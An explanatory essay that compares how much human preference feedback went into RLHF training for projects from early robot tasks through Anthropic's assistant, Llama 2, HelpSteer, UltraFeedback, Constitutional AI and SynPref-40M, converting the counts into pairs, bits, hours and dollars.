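Anthropic's data came in three portions, mostly from models with 52 billion parameters. The base portion has about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 from red-teaming. Its replies came from Anthropic's initial model, which had learned to behave as though it had just read examples of good conversations. The second portion has 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 from red-teaming. It used rejection sampling, in which the model usually wrote 16 candidate replies and a reward model trained on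 the base data selected the best to show to workers. The online portion has 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and none from red-teaming. It came from models already trained with RLHF, which Anthropic updated roughly every week for about five weeks.

Together these make about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, or 162,000 in all. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons, so the set holds roughly 40,000 conversations. Workers also marked how strong each preference was, and Bai and colleagues left out the comparisons with the weakest mark, so people made more judgements than the published total.

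Anthropic supervised its labellers far less closely than Stiennon and colleagues had. It started with US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and found that about 20 of them had produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations and kept those who wrote varied and sophisticated ones, assuming that good conversationalists would also judge replies well. They hired others on Upwork after a similarly light check.

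Workers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Anthropic told them that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check facts, and they often preferred replies containing broken web links. They agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in the summarization project. Bai and colleagues hoped that a large and varied set of judgements would be as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks. If so, some of the 162,000 comparisons substituted for supervision. The researchers didn't build the smaller set, so we can't tell how many fewer comparisons it would have needed.

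In the red-teaming data, each conversation continued from the more harmful reply, so it tended to get worse with every turn. The data therefore contained many kinds of bad behaviour but few examples of an assistant steering a hostile conversation somewhere better, and collecting more data the same way would not have fixed this. Bai and colleagues believe that this imbalance made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to have workers choose the better reply.

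The two goals also conflicted, since the most harmless answer to a request is often a refusal. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, but a model trained on both learned to favour help in ordinary conversations and polite refusal of harmful requests. Training for harmlessness therefore required its own comparisons, which no amount of helpfulness data could have replaced. In a final test, workers preferred the assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, although Bai and colleagues caution that this may not hold for real tasks.

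### Llama 2: more than a million comparisons

Touvron and colleagues at Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for the Llama 2 chat models, nearly nine times Anthropic's total. Meta planned to release the models to the public, including for commercial use, and hoped they could replace closed products such as ChatGPT. It collected comparisons between pairs of responses instead of longer rankings like OpenAI's, mainly because it wanted as wide a variety of prompts as possible.

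Like Anthropic, Meta collected helpfulness and safety data separately, with different guidelines for each. Safety annotators concentrated on adversarial prompts, which are designed to draw out an unsafe answer. They chose the better response and recorded which responses were safe. In 18% of the safety comparisons only the preferred response was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. Meta excluded every comparison in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed people would find the safer one better. It trained a separate reward model for each goal because it expected a single model to struggle with the conflict between them.

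Each judgement for Llama 2 also took more reading than in the earlier projects. Meta's dialogues averaged 3.9 turns, and each example (the conversation so far plus one response) averaged about 800 tokens. By Meta's measurements, Anthropic's helpfulness data averaged 3.0 turns and about 250 tokens per example. Responses in Meta's data averaged 234 tokens, while OpenAI's summaries averaged 35.

Meta's annotators rated the strength of each preference on a four-step scale, and Meta kept comparisons at the lowest step ("negligibly better or unsure"), which Anthropic's rule would have removed. These comparisons are hard to learn from. On a test set of helpfulness judgements, Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted the annotator's choice 80.7% of the time when one response was significantly better, but 54.7% of the time when the difference was negligible, where chance would give 50%. Part of the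 gap between 162,000 and 1.4 million therefore comes from Meta's looser rule about which comparisons to count.

Broader behaviour probably doesn't explain most of the gap, since Anthropic's assistant was also meant to handle any text-based task. Meta stopped buying written demonstrations after 27,540 and chose to put its money into comparisons. Its researchers had reviewed 180 examples and found that the model's answers were often as good as the annotators', so they concluded that they could move more of the annotation effort to preferences.

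Touvron and colleagues also give a larger figure, 2,919,326, which adds seven public datasets to Meta's own. The individual counts add up to 2,920,903, so there is a small error somewhere. More than a million of the comparisons come from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Meta first used the public data to start training its reward models while it collected its own, and kept the public data because it did no apparent harm.

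Meta trained the two reward models on different mixtures of the pool. The helpfulness model used all of Meta's helpfulness data, plus an equal amount drawn from its safety data and the public sets. The safety model used Meta's safety data and Anthropic's red-teaming data, plus enough helpfulness data to make up a tenth of the mixture. The 2.9 million figure is therefore the total available, and 1.4 million is the better measure of the human effort that went into steering Llama 2.

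The same list shows why counts should come from the project that collected the data. Meta's figures for Anthropic's comparisons, 122,387 for helpfulness and 43,966 for red-teaming, are close to Anthropic's own. For OpenAI's summaries, however, Meta lists 176,625 comparisons, 2.7 times the 64,832 that Stiennon and colleagues report. Meta may also have counted the evaluation comparisons that OpenAI released with the main dataset.

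## Converting the published counts to a common unit

Llama 2's 1,418,091 comparisons are about 43 times the 33,207 items in InstructGPT's reward-model training set. But each InstructGPT item is a prompt for which a labeller ranked between four and nine responses, whereas Meta's annotators chose between two. In a common unit, Llama 2's dataset is between 1.2 and 9.3 times as large as InstructGPT's, depending on the unit. By contrast, converting to hours or dollars makes the gap between simulated robots and chat assistants much wider than it is in the raw counts.

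### From rankings to pairs

Someone who ranks K responses also settles, for any two of them, which is better. Each response pairs with K − 1 others, and halving the total avoids counting every pair twice, so one ranking holds K(K − 1)/2 pairs. That makes 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. For InstructGPT's whole training set:

- if every ranking had four responses, 33,207 × 6 = 199,242 pairs;
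- if every ranking had nine, 33,207 × 36 = 1,195,452 pairs.

The actual number of pairs lies between these two totals, minus the tied pairs that the engineers dropped. Llama 2 has 7.1 times as many pairs as the lower total and 1.2 times as many as the higher one. OpenAI's rough ratio of ten pairs per prompt would match rankings of five responses and give a total of about 332,000 pairs.

The 43-fold lead in prompts is also uncertain because it counts every Llama 2 comparison as a separate prompt. Lambert explains that when people state a preference at every turn, engineers can split one conversation into many training prompts. Anthropic's 162,000 comparisons came from about 40,000 conversations. Meta's dialogues averaged 3.9 turns, so its 1.4 million comparisons may also come from far fewer conversations.

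### Why 36 pairs are worth less than 36 comparisons

Counting pairs overstates how much feedback InstructGPT used, because the pairs in a ranking depend on one another. If a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, comparing A with C adds nothing new. The six pairs from four responses could come out in 64 ways if they were independent, but four responses can be ranked in only 24 orders. One mistake can also affect many pairs. A labeller who misreads the prompt may get all 36 pairs in a ranking of nine responses wrong, while 36 labellers working on 36 prompts would probably make different mistakes.

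OpenAI ran into this dependence during training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the engineers first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. After a single pass through the data, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it memorised its training examples and did worse on new ones. Each response appeared in up to eight pairs, so one pass trained the model on the same text repeatedly. The engineers then treated all the pairs from a prompt as one training item. This stopped the overfitting and saved computing, since the network had to process each response only once.

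Bits of information are a better unit for data like this. Four responses can be ranked in 24 orders, so if all are equally likely, one ranking carries log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, or about 18.5 bits. In general, a ranking of K responses without ties carries at most log₂(K!) bits, and a choice between two responses carries at most 1. This is close to the number of comparisons needed to sort the responses by hand. Someone who compares two at a time in the most efficient sequence can rank four responses with at most 5 comparisons and nine with at most 19, and the order of the remaining pairs follows from those.

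| Unit | InstructGPT, four responses per ranking | InstructGPT, nine responses per ranking | Llama 2 | Llama 2's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 33,207 | 33,207 | Up to 1,418,091 | 43 times |
| Pairs | 199,242 | 1,195,452 | 1,418,091 | 7.1 to 1.2 times |
| Bits, at most | 152,000 | 613,000 | 1,418,000 | 9.3 to 2.3 times |

These bit counts cover only the order of the responses, but many projects also recorded how strong each preference was. Anthropic used an eight-point scale but, as Lambert notes, reduced the answers to a choice between two responses for training. Meta's scale had four steps in either direction, so it also allowed eight answers, which would raise the maximum from 1 bit to 3. The extra detail helped little in practice. When Touvron and colleagues added preference strength to the loss, their helpfulness reward model's average accuracy rose from 62.5% to 63.0%.

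### Allowing for noisy labels

The maximum assumes that nobody makes a mistake, so it can be misleading, as Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 summarizers show. Choosing the best of four summaries settles three pairs and carries up to 2 bits. Their 60,000 choices could therefore have held 120,000 bits, nearly twice the maximum for the 64,832 pairwise comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues used a year later. Yet the 2019 models mostly copied text from their input, while the later models wrote real summaries.

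A rough correction uses the rate at which labellers and researchers agreed. Suppose that, on any pair, each of them matches some shared standard with probability q, and that they err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

The 77% agreement in the 2020 summarization project gives q = 0.87, and the 63% in Anthropic's gives q = 0.75. The information that one label then carries about the shared standard is

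1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

which comes to 0.44 bits for the summaries and 0.20 for Anthropic's conversations. Multiplied by the number of comparisons, that makes about 28,000 bits for the summarization project and 32,000 for Anthropic's. Anthropic collected 2.5 times as many comparisons but, on this reckoning, only slightly more information.

This model is crude. People may disagree because they want different things, in which case there is no single standard to recover, and some of Anthropic's pairs may have been closer in quality. But close pairs also give the reward model less information, so the correction is probably in the right direction.

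Converting the counts would probably reduce Llama 2's lead as well. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted 63% of annotators' choices on its own test set. In a separate OpenAI experiment, reward models predicted 72% of the choices made by the InstructGPT labellers whose data they were trained on. The two test sets differ, so label noise may not explain the whole gap. Still, Touvron and colleagues report that annotators marked a growing share of pairs as "negligibly better" or unsure as the chat model improved, because it became harder to choose between two good answers. The later batches were also the largest, with the last three of 14 containing 45% of all the comparisons.

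### Hours of work

Contractors took three to five seconds to compare two robot clips, but comparing text takes much longer. OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports that labellers comparing summaries of book passages took 2.5 minutes to read a passage and another 1.5 minutes for each comparison. They usually made three comparisons per passage, so the average was 2.3 minutes per comparison, including reading time. The paper also gives a rougher estimate of 10 to 15 minutes for three comparisons, or up to five minutes each.

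At 2.3 minutes each, Llama 2's comparisons would have taken about 54,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 27 people. The final weekly batch alone, with 249,356 comparisons, would have taken about 240 people a 40-hour week. At 1.5 to five minutes each, the full set would have taken 35,000 to 118,000 hours. These are estimates by analogy, since Meta's annotators read dialogues instead of book passages and also had to write the prompts.

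By the same method, the 700 labels for a robot task took about 47 minutes. Llama 2 used roughly 2,000 times as many labels and 70,000 times as many hours. InstructGPT's labeling time is harder to estimate. If each ranking took ten minutes, which is only a guess, the training set would have taken about 5,500 hours, a tenth of the central estimate for Llama 2.

The amount of text provides a check that doesn't depend on reading speed. Each pair of responses in Meta's data averaged 468 tokens, so the annotators had about 664 million tokens of responses to judge. The same calculation, using Meta's measurements of Anthropic's data, gives about 26 million tokens. Llama 2 therefore had nearly nine times as many comparisons as Anthropic's assistant, but about 26 times as much response text.

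Researchers can also collect more comparisons per hour by showing people shorter clips. Christiano and colleagues used clips of a second or two, whereas two earlier studies had people compare whole runs. By their estimate, they gathered about 100 times as many comparisons as those studies but needed less than ten times as much human time. Judging by the counts alone would therefore greatly overstate how much human time the newer method needed.

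Bits per hour also do not show which kind of feedback is best. In the book project, writing a summary took 6.5 minutes, including reading, and the researchers thought a written summary might carry thousands of bits, while a comparison carries less than one. Reinforcement learning from comparisons still had the advantage, and the advantage was clearer when they plotted results against human time. Many of the bits in a written summary presumably encode its exact wording, which has little to do with what makes a summary good.

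### Money

Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of 5,000 labels at $36, which is 0.7 cents per label, or about $5 for a robot task. The only estimate for Llama 2 comes from an outsider. In the blog post *Llama 2: an incredible open LLM* (2023), Lambert put the cost of the preference data at about $25 million at market rates, or nearly $18 per comparison.

The $25 million estimate is shaky. The body of the same post also gives figures of $20 million and "$8million+", and Lambert explains in a note at the top that an earlier estimate was wrong by a factor of two because he had priced prompts instead of comparisons. At 2.3 minutes per comparison, $25 million works out to about $460 an hour, and even $8 million at five minutes each works out to $68. Either the price covers a lot besides labellers' pay, such as the vendor's margin, management and rejected work, or the estimate is too high.

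Lambert also writes that Meta took a consensus of three votes on each pair. If Meta did this for the training data, the 1.4 million comparisons would represent 4.3 million judgements. That seems unlikely, because Touvron and colleagues say that the annotator who wrote a prompt also chose between the two responses.

Llama 2's preference labels cost between 1.6 million and 5 million times as much as those for a 2017 robot task. The number of labels accounts for a factor of about 2,000. The price per label, which rose from under a cent to between $6 and $18, accounts for a further factor of 800 to 2,400. The robot-task price assumes the US minimum wage, while the Llama 2 prices assume a specialist vendor's rates, so the dollar ratio is a poor measure of how much feedback either learner needed.

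### One dataset, several sizes

Even with an agreed unit, researchers can report different sizes for the same dataset. OpenAI reported 64,832 comparisons for its summaries, but Touvron and colleagues list 176,625. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI model that answers questions by browsing the web, they list 13,333, about a third fewer than the 19,578 that OpenAI released.

The format of the WebGPT release suggests that Meta may have removed ties, which would explain some of the shortfall. Each answer in a pair has a score from −1 to 1, the two scores add up to zero, and an answer counts as preferred only if its score is positive. If both scores are zero, neither answer is preferred, so the pair can't be used to train a reward model that learns only from which answer was chosen. Meta may also have set some pairs aside for testing. OpenAI's own count includes only the comparisons marked as suitable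 for reward modelling by the end of the project, so it also differs from the number of judgements people made.

The two discrepancies are in opposite directions, so no single correction would fix both. According to Meta's list, OpenAI needed 13 times as many comparisons for summaries as for web-based answers, but the ratio in the original counts is 3.3.

### The projects side by side

The table below uses the original counts. Pairs and hours for control tasks are per task, because each task had its own reward model. A choice among four options counts as three pairs. A dash means there is no published figure to work from.

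| Project | Range of behaviour | Prompts or tasks | Pairs | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | One movement per learner | 8 tasks | 700 | 0.6 to 1 |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | One game per learner | 7 games | 5,500 | About 5 |
| Christiano and colleagues, new behaviours | One stunt or driving style per learner | 3 tasks | 800 to 1,300 | About 1 |
| Ibarz and colleagues, Atari with demonstrations | One game per learner | 9 games | 3,400 or 6,800 | 5 or 9, plus demonstrations |
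| Lee and colleagues, new behaviours | One movement per learner | 4 tasks | 50 to 200 | 0.1 to 0.3 (estimate) |
| Lee and colleagues, robot arm | One manipulation per learner, varied positions | 6 tasks | 2,500 to 50,000 | None (program) |
| Park and colleagues | One movement or manipulation per learner | Walker, Window Open and Hammer | 100 to 10,000 | None (program) |
| Hejna and Sadigh | One manipulation per learner, after ten related tasks | 6 tasks | Up to 2,500, plus the earlier tasks | None (program) |
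| Ziegler and colleagues, style | Cheerful or descriptive fiction | Up to 5,000 excerpts | 15,000 | — |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | Summaries of posts or news | About 50,000 texts | 180,000 | — |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | — | 64,832 | Thousands |
| *WebGPT* | Answers to questions, with web sources | — | 19,578 | — |
| InstructGPT | Ten categories of customer request | 33,207 prompts | 199,242 to 1,195,452, before ties | — |
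| Bai and colleagues | Any text task, plus resisting misuse | About 40,000 conversations | 162,000 | — |
| Touvron and colleagues | General chat, plus safety | Up to 1,418,091 prompts | 1,418,091 | 35,000 to 118,000 (estimate) |

The jump from control tasks to general assistants remains after the conversion. InstructGPT's rankings hold at most 152,000 to 613,000 bits, which is 28 to 112 times the maximum of 5,500 bits for the labels of one Atari game. One InstructGPT model handled ten categories of request, while each control learner handled a single task, so the 2017 tasks can also be added together. This narrows the gap, because the fifteen benchmark tasks took 44,100 human labels in all, and InstructGPT's maximum in bits is 3.5 to 14 times that number.

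Much less of the later jump, from tens of thousands to more than a million, remains after conversion to bits if it is measured from InstructGPT. The 43-fold increase becomes an increase of 2.3 to 9.3 times, and label noise probably reduces it further. Measured from Anthropic's assistant, nearly all of the ninefold increase remains, because Anthropic and Meta both counted choices between two responses. However, Anthropic left out the weakest preferences, which Meta kept, and Meta left out safety comparisons in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

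## Preference datasets released since Llama 2 and who labels them

The size of a preference dataset is a poor guide to the human effort behind it unless we also know who did the judging. Meta paid people to make the 1.4 million comparisons behind Llama 2. Many other datasets get their judgements in other ways, and some are far larger. SynPref-40M, which Skywork AI assembled in 2025, holds 40 million pairs of responses, about 28 times Llama 2's total, but people probably judged only around 100,000 of them.

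### Votes on forums and in a public arena

The easiest judgements to collect are ones that people have already made for their own purposes. Readers on StackExchange and Reddit vote on answers to questions, so researchers can pair two answers and treat the more popular one as preferred. Touvron and colleagues' list of comparison data includes 1,038,480 pairs from StackExchange and 74,882 from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which draws on Reddit. Together, these pairs, which Meta didn't have to ask anyone to label, make up 38% of the 2.9 million comparisons in the list.

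These totals depend on how researchers form the pairs. A question with ten answers gives up to 45 pairs, and a pair may reflect hundreds of votes or only three. Forum readers vote mostly on answers that people wrote, so they rarely judge the mistakes language models make.

Chatbot Arena, a public website, avoids that second problem. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site's operators have released sets of these votes, including one of about 55,000, one of about 100,000 and, in 2025, Arena 140K, which has about 140,000.

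In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the paper that introduced SynPref-40M, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on each of nearly 40 public datasets with the same recipe and scored each model on seven benchmarks, which mostly measure how often a reward model gives the better response the higher score. The models trained on 55,000 and 100,000 Arena votes were the best at predicting other Arena votes, with 67.1% and 69.4%. Across all seven benchmarks, however, they averaged only 62.5 and 61.7, near the bottom. On RM-Bench, where the wrong answer may differ from the right one by a single word and is sometimes longer or better formatted, they scored 55.6 and 58.4, well below most of the other models. A plausible reading is that Arena votes are a good record of what visitors like at a glance, and that collecting more of them mostly improves that record.

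### Paid annotators: the HelpSteer series

NVIDIA has continued to pay people for judgements, but for far fewer than Meta. *HelpSteer2*, by Wang, Dong and colleagues, describes a 2024 dataset of 10,681 pairs. Over 95% of its prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users post their conversations. The researchers sorted the prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly across them. They removed non-English prompts and most programming prompts because the annotators weren't expected to judge those.

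About 1,000 annotators in the US, hired through Scale AI, rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated every response, and two more were added if the first three disagreed strongly about its helpfulness. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed best and dropped pairs of responses on which even those three differed widely. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), rose from 0.47 in the first batches to 0.71 after clearer guidelines and closer checks, and to 0.79 after the final filtering.

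NVIDIA and Scale AI excluded about half of the annotations. If they kept three people's ratings for each pair, annotators probably made about 64,000 assessments in all, six times the published count. That is nearly the same as the 64,832 comparisons in OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, but most of OpenAI's comparisons covered new pairs, whereas NVIDIA had several people rate each of a small number of pairs to establish agreement.

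Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on several datasets and scored each version on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each have a better and a worse response. The version trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%. The version trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and red-teaming comparisons, which are about 15 times as numerous, scored 73.9%. Training on the first HelpSteer dataset, for which only one person rated each response, produced a score of 66.1%.

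Better labelling doesn't fully explain these gaps. HelpSteer2's responses came from newer and more varied models, so its pairs look more like those in the benchmark. The researchers also chose the weights for the five ratings by searching for those that scored best on RewardBench itself. This probably helped only slightly, since using helpfulness alone lowered their larger model's score by one point.

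The annotators had also stated a direct preference between the two responses in each pair, on a six-step scale with no option for a tie. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released these choices separately. In the raw data, the annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.49. The researchers then removed the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement and the 22% whose average preference was zero, which left 7,118 pairs and a kappa of 0.88. A later NVIDIA paper counts 9,125 pairs in the same dataset because it includes the pairs that averaged zero.

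A reward model trained on these preferences scored 94.1% on RewardBench, the highest of more than 140 models in October 2024. The researchers had first trained it on the helpfulness ratings, and they adjusted it again after the preference training. The best version trained on the preferences alone scored 92.7%.

#### What a fourfold increase bought

In the third round, NVIDIA collected more data and covered more kinds of task. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 40,476 pairs from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. General prompts make up 46% of the pairs, programming 22%, other languages 20%, and science and mathematics 12%. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the science prompts, work experience for the programming ones and fluency for the other languages. They could search the web but weren't allowed to use language models. Three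 to five people judged each pair, for a total of at least 120,000 human judgments.

Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on different parts of this dataset and on older datasets. They tested it on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers to hard questions.

| Training data | Pairs | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125, including ties | 77.3 | 68.6 |
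| All of HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| English parts only | 32,413 | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Multilingual part only | 8,063 | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| Science and mathematics only | 4,918 | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| Programming only | 8,857 | 73.5 | 72.0 |

Using more than four times as many pairs raised the two scores by 1.2 and 0.3 points. The science part, an eighth of the data, did as well as the full dataset. The multilingual part did better on both tests, mainly because it produced a reward model that was less biased toward long answers. When the wrong answer was longer than the right one, the English-trained model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell from 84.7% to 78.3%.

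The reward model trained on the 8,063 multilingual labels did worse than the English one when Wang and colleagues used each to train a policy. The English model raised the policy's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, from 62.4 to 87.0. The multilingual model raised it only to 69.8, less than an older reward model trained on HelpSteer2 data. A language model grades Arena Hard and may favor long answers, so neither ranking is decisive. But which labels are best depends on the test, which makes it hard to say how many ordinary labels one good label is worth.

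### Replacing human harmlessness labels with a list of principles

Anthropic began to replace people as judges before Llama 2 came out. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted an assistant that was harmless without being evasive, and they used no human labels of which responses were harmful. Their method has two stages:

1. A model that is already helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke harm. It then criticises its answer in light of a written principle and rewrites it, often several times with different principles. The engineers train a fresh model on the rewritten answers.
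2. The new model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A language model receives both, along with a principle, as a multiple-choice question about which is better. Its answers become the preference labels for a reward model, and the rest of the training follows ordinary RLHF.

The second stage used 182,831 machine-labelled harmlessness comparisons, about four times the 44,000 that Anthropic's workers had made for its earlier assistant. The reward model also learned from 135,296 human helpfulness comparisons, so people still supplied 43% of the labels. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a model generated the other 140,335.

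The remaining human input on harmlessness was about ten principles and a few worked examples. The researchers admit that their choice of principles was fairly ad hoc. Machine labeling also saves work after the first round of training, because a developer who changes the objective can rewrite a principle and have the model relabel everything. With human labels, the same change could require a new dataset.

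Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human harmlessness labels. The comparison isn't quite even, because Anthropic told these testers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, whereas its earlier workers had rewarded evasion. Some of the improvement may come from clearer instructions, which human labellers could have followed too.

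### UltraFeedback: GPT-4 as the only judge

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, applied machine labelling to general chat. They gathered 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, responded to each instruction. Given all four responses together, GPT-4 scored each one from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a reason for each score.

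No person judged the responses in the dataset. Its size can reasonably be counted in at least four ways: 63,967 instructions, 255,864 responses, 340,025 preference pairs or more than a million individual scores. Each instruction has four responses, which form six pairs, so there could have been about 384,000 pairs. The missing 11% are presumably ties.

To compare GPT-4's labels with people's, the researchers had three students judge 400 pairs, with ties allowed. GPT-4's labels matched an individual student's 59.7% of the time, slightly more often than the students' labels matched one another's, and matched the majority of the three 68.6% of the time. Chance would give 33%. On this evidence, one GPT-4 label is about as good as one student's. But a thousand GPT-4 labels aren't necessarily as good as labels from a thousand students, because different people's mistakes tend to cancel out, while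 a single judge tends to repeat the same ones.

Adding human labels to UltraFeedback taught a reward model what the groups who supplied them preferred, but apparently little that carried over to another group. A model trained only on UltraFeedback predicted human choices 66.8% of the time, averaged over four older datasets. Cui and colleagues then mixed in human judgements from three of those datasets, including SHP. Accuracy rose by 4 to 7 points on those three, but by only 0.1 points on the fourth, WebGPT, which they had left out of the training.

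### SynPref-40M: people guiding the machines

Skywork's researchers pooled 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or responses written by language models. The researchers had to determine which of the existing labels to trust.

Liu and colleagues did this in two stages. The first had eight rounds and covered up to about a million pairs. Language models described each pair, noting for example how controversial it was and what a good answer would need. Human annotators then checked some of the pairs, which became the "gold" set. Language models labelled others, using similar gold pairs as examples of human judgement, and these became the "silver" set. The researchers trained a reward model on the silver set, tested it on the gold set, and used its mistakes to choose which pairs to label next.

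If the reward model gives probability p to the response people chose, the system retrieves 8 × (1 − p) similar pairs, rounded up. It retrieves one pair at p = 0.9 and four at p = 0.6. If p is 0.5 or less, meaning the reward model failed to pick that response, the system retrieves eight. More labelling effort therefore goes to the kinds of question on which the reward model does worst.

The second stage covered the remaining pairs without human involvement. The researchers checked the original labels using a reward model trained only on gold pairs and the best model from the first stage, and used language models to settle many of the disagreements. They kept about 26 million pairs. They later reversed the labels on some of the other 14 million, assuming the worse response had been marked as better, and included those pairs when training an experimental model.

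#### How many judgements people made

The paper gives only an upper bound for the gold set: people fully verified "fewer than 500K" pairs, or less than 2% of the 26 million that survived. It also reports a pace of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for roughly nine months. Over 39 weeks, that makes 78,000 to 117,000 annotations, or 0.3% to 0.45% of the total. This lower estimate is probably closer to the truth, because the team had fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers. At the reported 10 to 70 cents a pair, the annotation would have cost between $8,000 and $82,000.

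Even these judgements involved language models. Skywork's annotators, unlike NVIDIA's, could consult them, and for many factual questions a model checked the answers beforehand. A person still made the final choice. However, the public pool already contained some human labels from earlier projects, which the estimate of 78,000 to 117,000 leaves out.

#### Size against quality

The best standard model trained on the 26 million pairs has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks. Adding the reversed pairs raised the average to 88.6. The previous best open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. A model trained on HelpSteer2 alone with the same recipe averaged 63.6, and one trained on UltraFeedback averaged 68.8.

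This result is weaker evidence against HelpSteer2 than it looks, because Skywork's recipe needs choices, and NVIDIA's researchers had already found that turning HelpSteer2's separate ratings into choices works relatively poorly. But NVIDIA's own 70-billion-parameter model, trained on both ratings and preferences, also averaged only 71.6 despite scoring 93.9 on RewardBench. A few thousand careful pairs were therefore enough to do very well on one popular test but not across newer, harder ones.

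Liu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of size from that of checking, using an earlier version of their pool with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve their initial reward model. The model kept improving when they added checked pairs, and most of the gain came in the second stage, which was fully automated.

A smaller experiment, limited to the first round, suggests that much of this depended on people. Filtering the data with language models, without human guidance, raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be noise. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs raised the score by 0.9 points over unguided machine filtering.

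The information and tools annotators had also affected how much their labels improved the model, which a raw count of labels doesn't capture. In a separate test, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the starting model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also saw the machine-written descriptions, and 3.2 when they could check facts with search engines and language models. The three groups of pairs were similar, so most of the difference presumably comes from better-informed judgements.

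Liu and colleagues also point out that 290,000 of their curated pairs, 1.8% of the earlier pool, were enough to train a model that beat the previous best open model. That count understates the feedback behind the result, because choosing and correcting those pairs relied on the gold set and on reward models trained on it.

### What developers disclose

Companies can usually say how they made the datasets they release, but much less is public about the data behind well-known chat models. Wang and colleagues complained in *HelpSteer2* that most models using preference data, among them GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, came with little detail about it. Meta disclosed less for Llama 3 than for Llama 2. It gave a combined figure of 10 million samples for fine-tuning and preference modelling, without separating out how many were comparisons or how many of those came from people.

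A total alone isn't much better. According to Liu and colleagues, the developers of InternLM2, a family of English and Chinese models, trained its reward models on 2.4 million private preference pairs, so outsiders can't check how many are duplicates or how carefully they were labelled. The reward model with 20 billion parameters averaged 67.1 on Skywork's benchmarks, below NVIDIA's larger model, which was trained on 7,118 preferences and their accompanying ratings.

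Indirect evidence suggests that human judgement remains in demand. Wang and colleagues note in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to annotate data in 2025, even though they had the strongest models available as judges. Some of those specialists may have been writing answers or tests instead of comparing responses. The hiring also doesn't show how many comparisons were collected, so it provides no human preference count for any 2025 or 2026 model to compare with Llama 2's 1.4 million.

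*Constitutional AI* argues that even if the labels are published, nobody can grasp the combined effect of tens of thousands of comparisons by reading them, whereas anyone can read ten principles. The principles show what a model's developers were trying to achieve, though they don't determine how the model will apply them.

### What size measures when a machine does the judging

The table below lists the published size of each set separately from the number of times people judged its pairs. The last column gives the average score in Skywork's tests, where available.

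| Dataset | Who judged | Published pairs | Human judgements | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange, in Meta's list | Forum voters | 1,038,480 | Unknown number of votes | — |
| SHP, in Meta's list | Forum voters | 74,882 | Unknown number of votes | — |
| Arena releases | Website visitors | About 55,000, 100,000 and 140,000 | One vote per pair | 62.5, 61.7 and — |
| HelpSteer2 | Paid annotators | 10,681 | About 64,000 (estimate) | 63.6 |
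| HelpSteer2-Preference | Paid annotators | 7,118 | Usually 3 to 5 per pair | — |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Paid specialists and others | 40,476 | At least 120,000 | 68.2 |
| Constitutional AI, harmlessness | Language model | 182,831 | None | — |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 340,025 | None | 68.8 |
| SynPref-40M | People and language models | 40 million, 26 million kept | 78,000 to 117,000 (estimate) | 85.8 |

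Each machine-labelled pair gives a reward model an example of the judge's standard applied to one more prompt, so the number of such pairs mainly measures how widely developers have applied that standard and how much computing they have paid for. Liu and colleagues suggest prices of 50 cents for a human label, 5 cents for a label from a language model given human examples, and 1 cent for a pair in the automatic stage. At those prices, a set like SynPref-40M with 100,000 human labels would cost about $485,000. The human labels would make up 0.25% of the pairs and a tenth of the cost.

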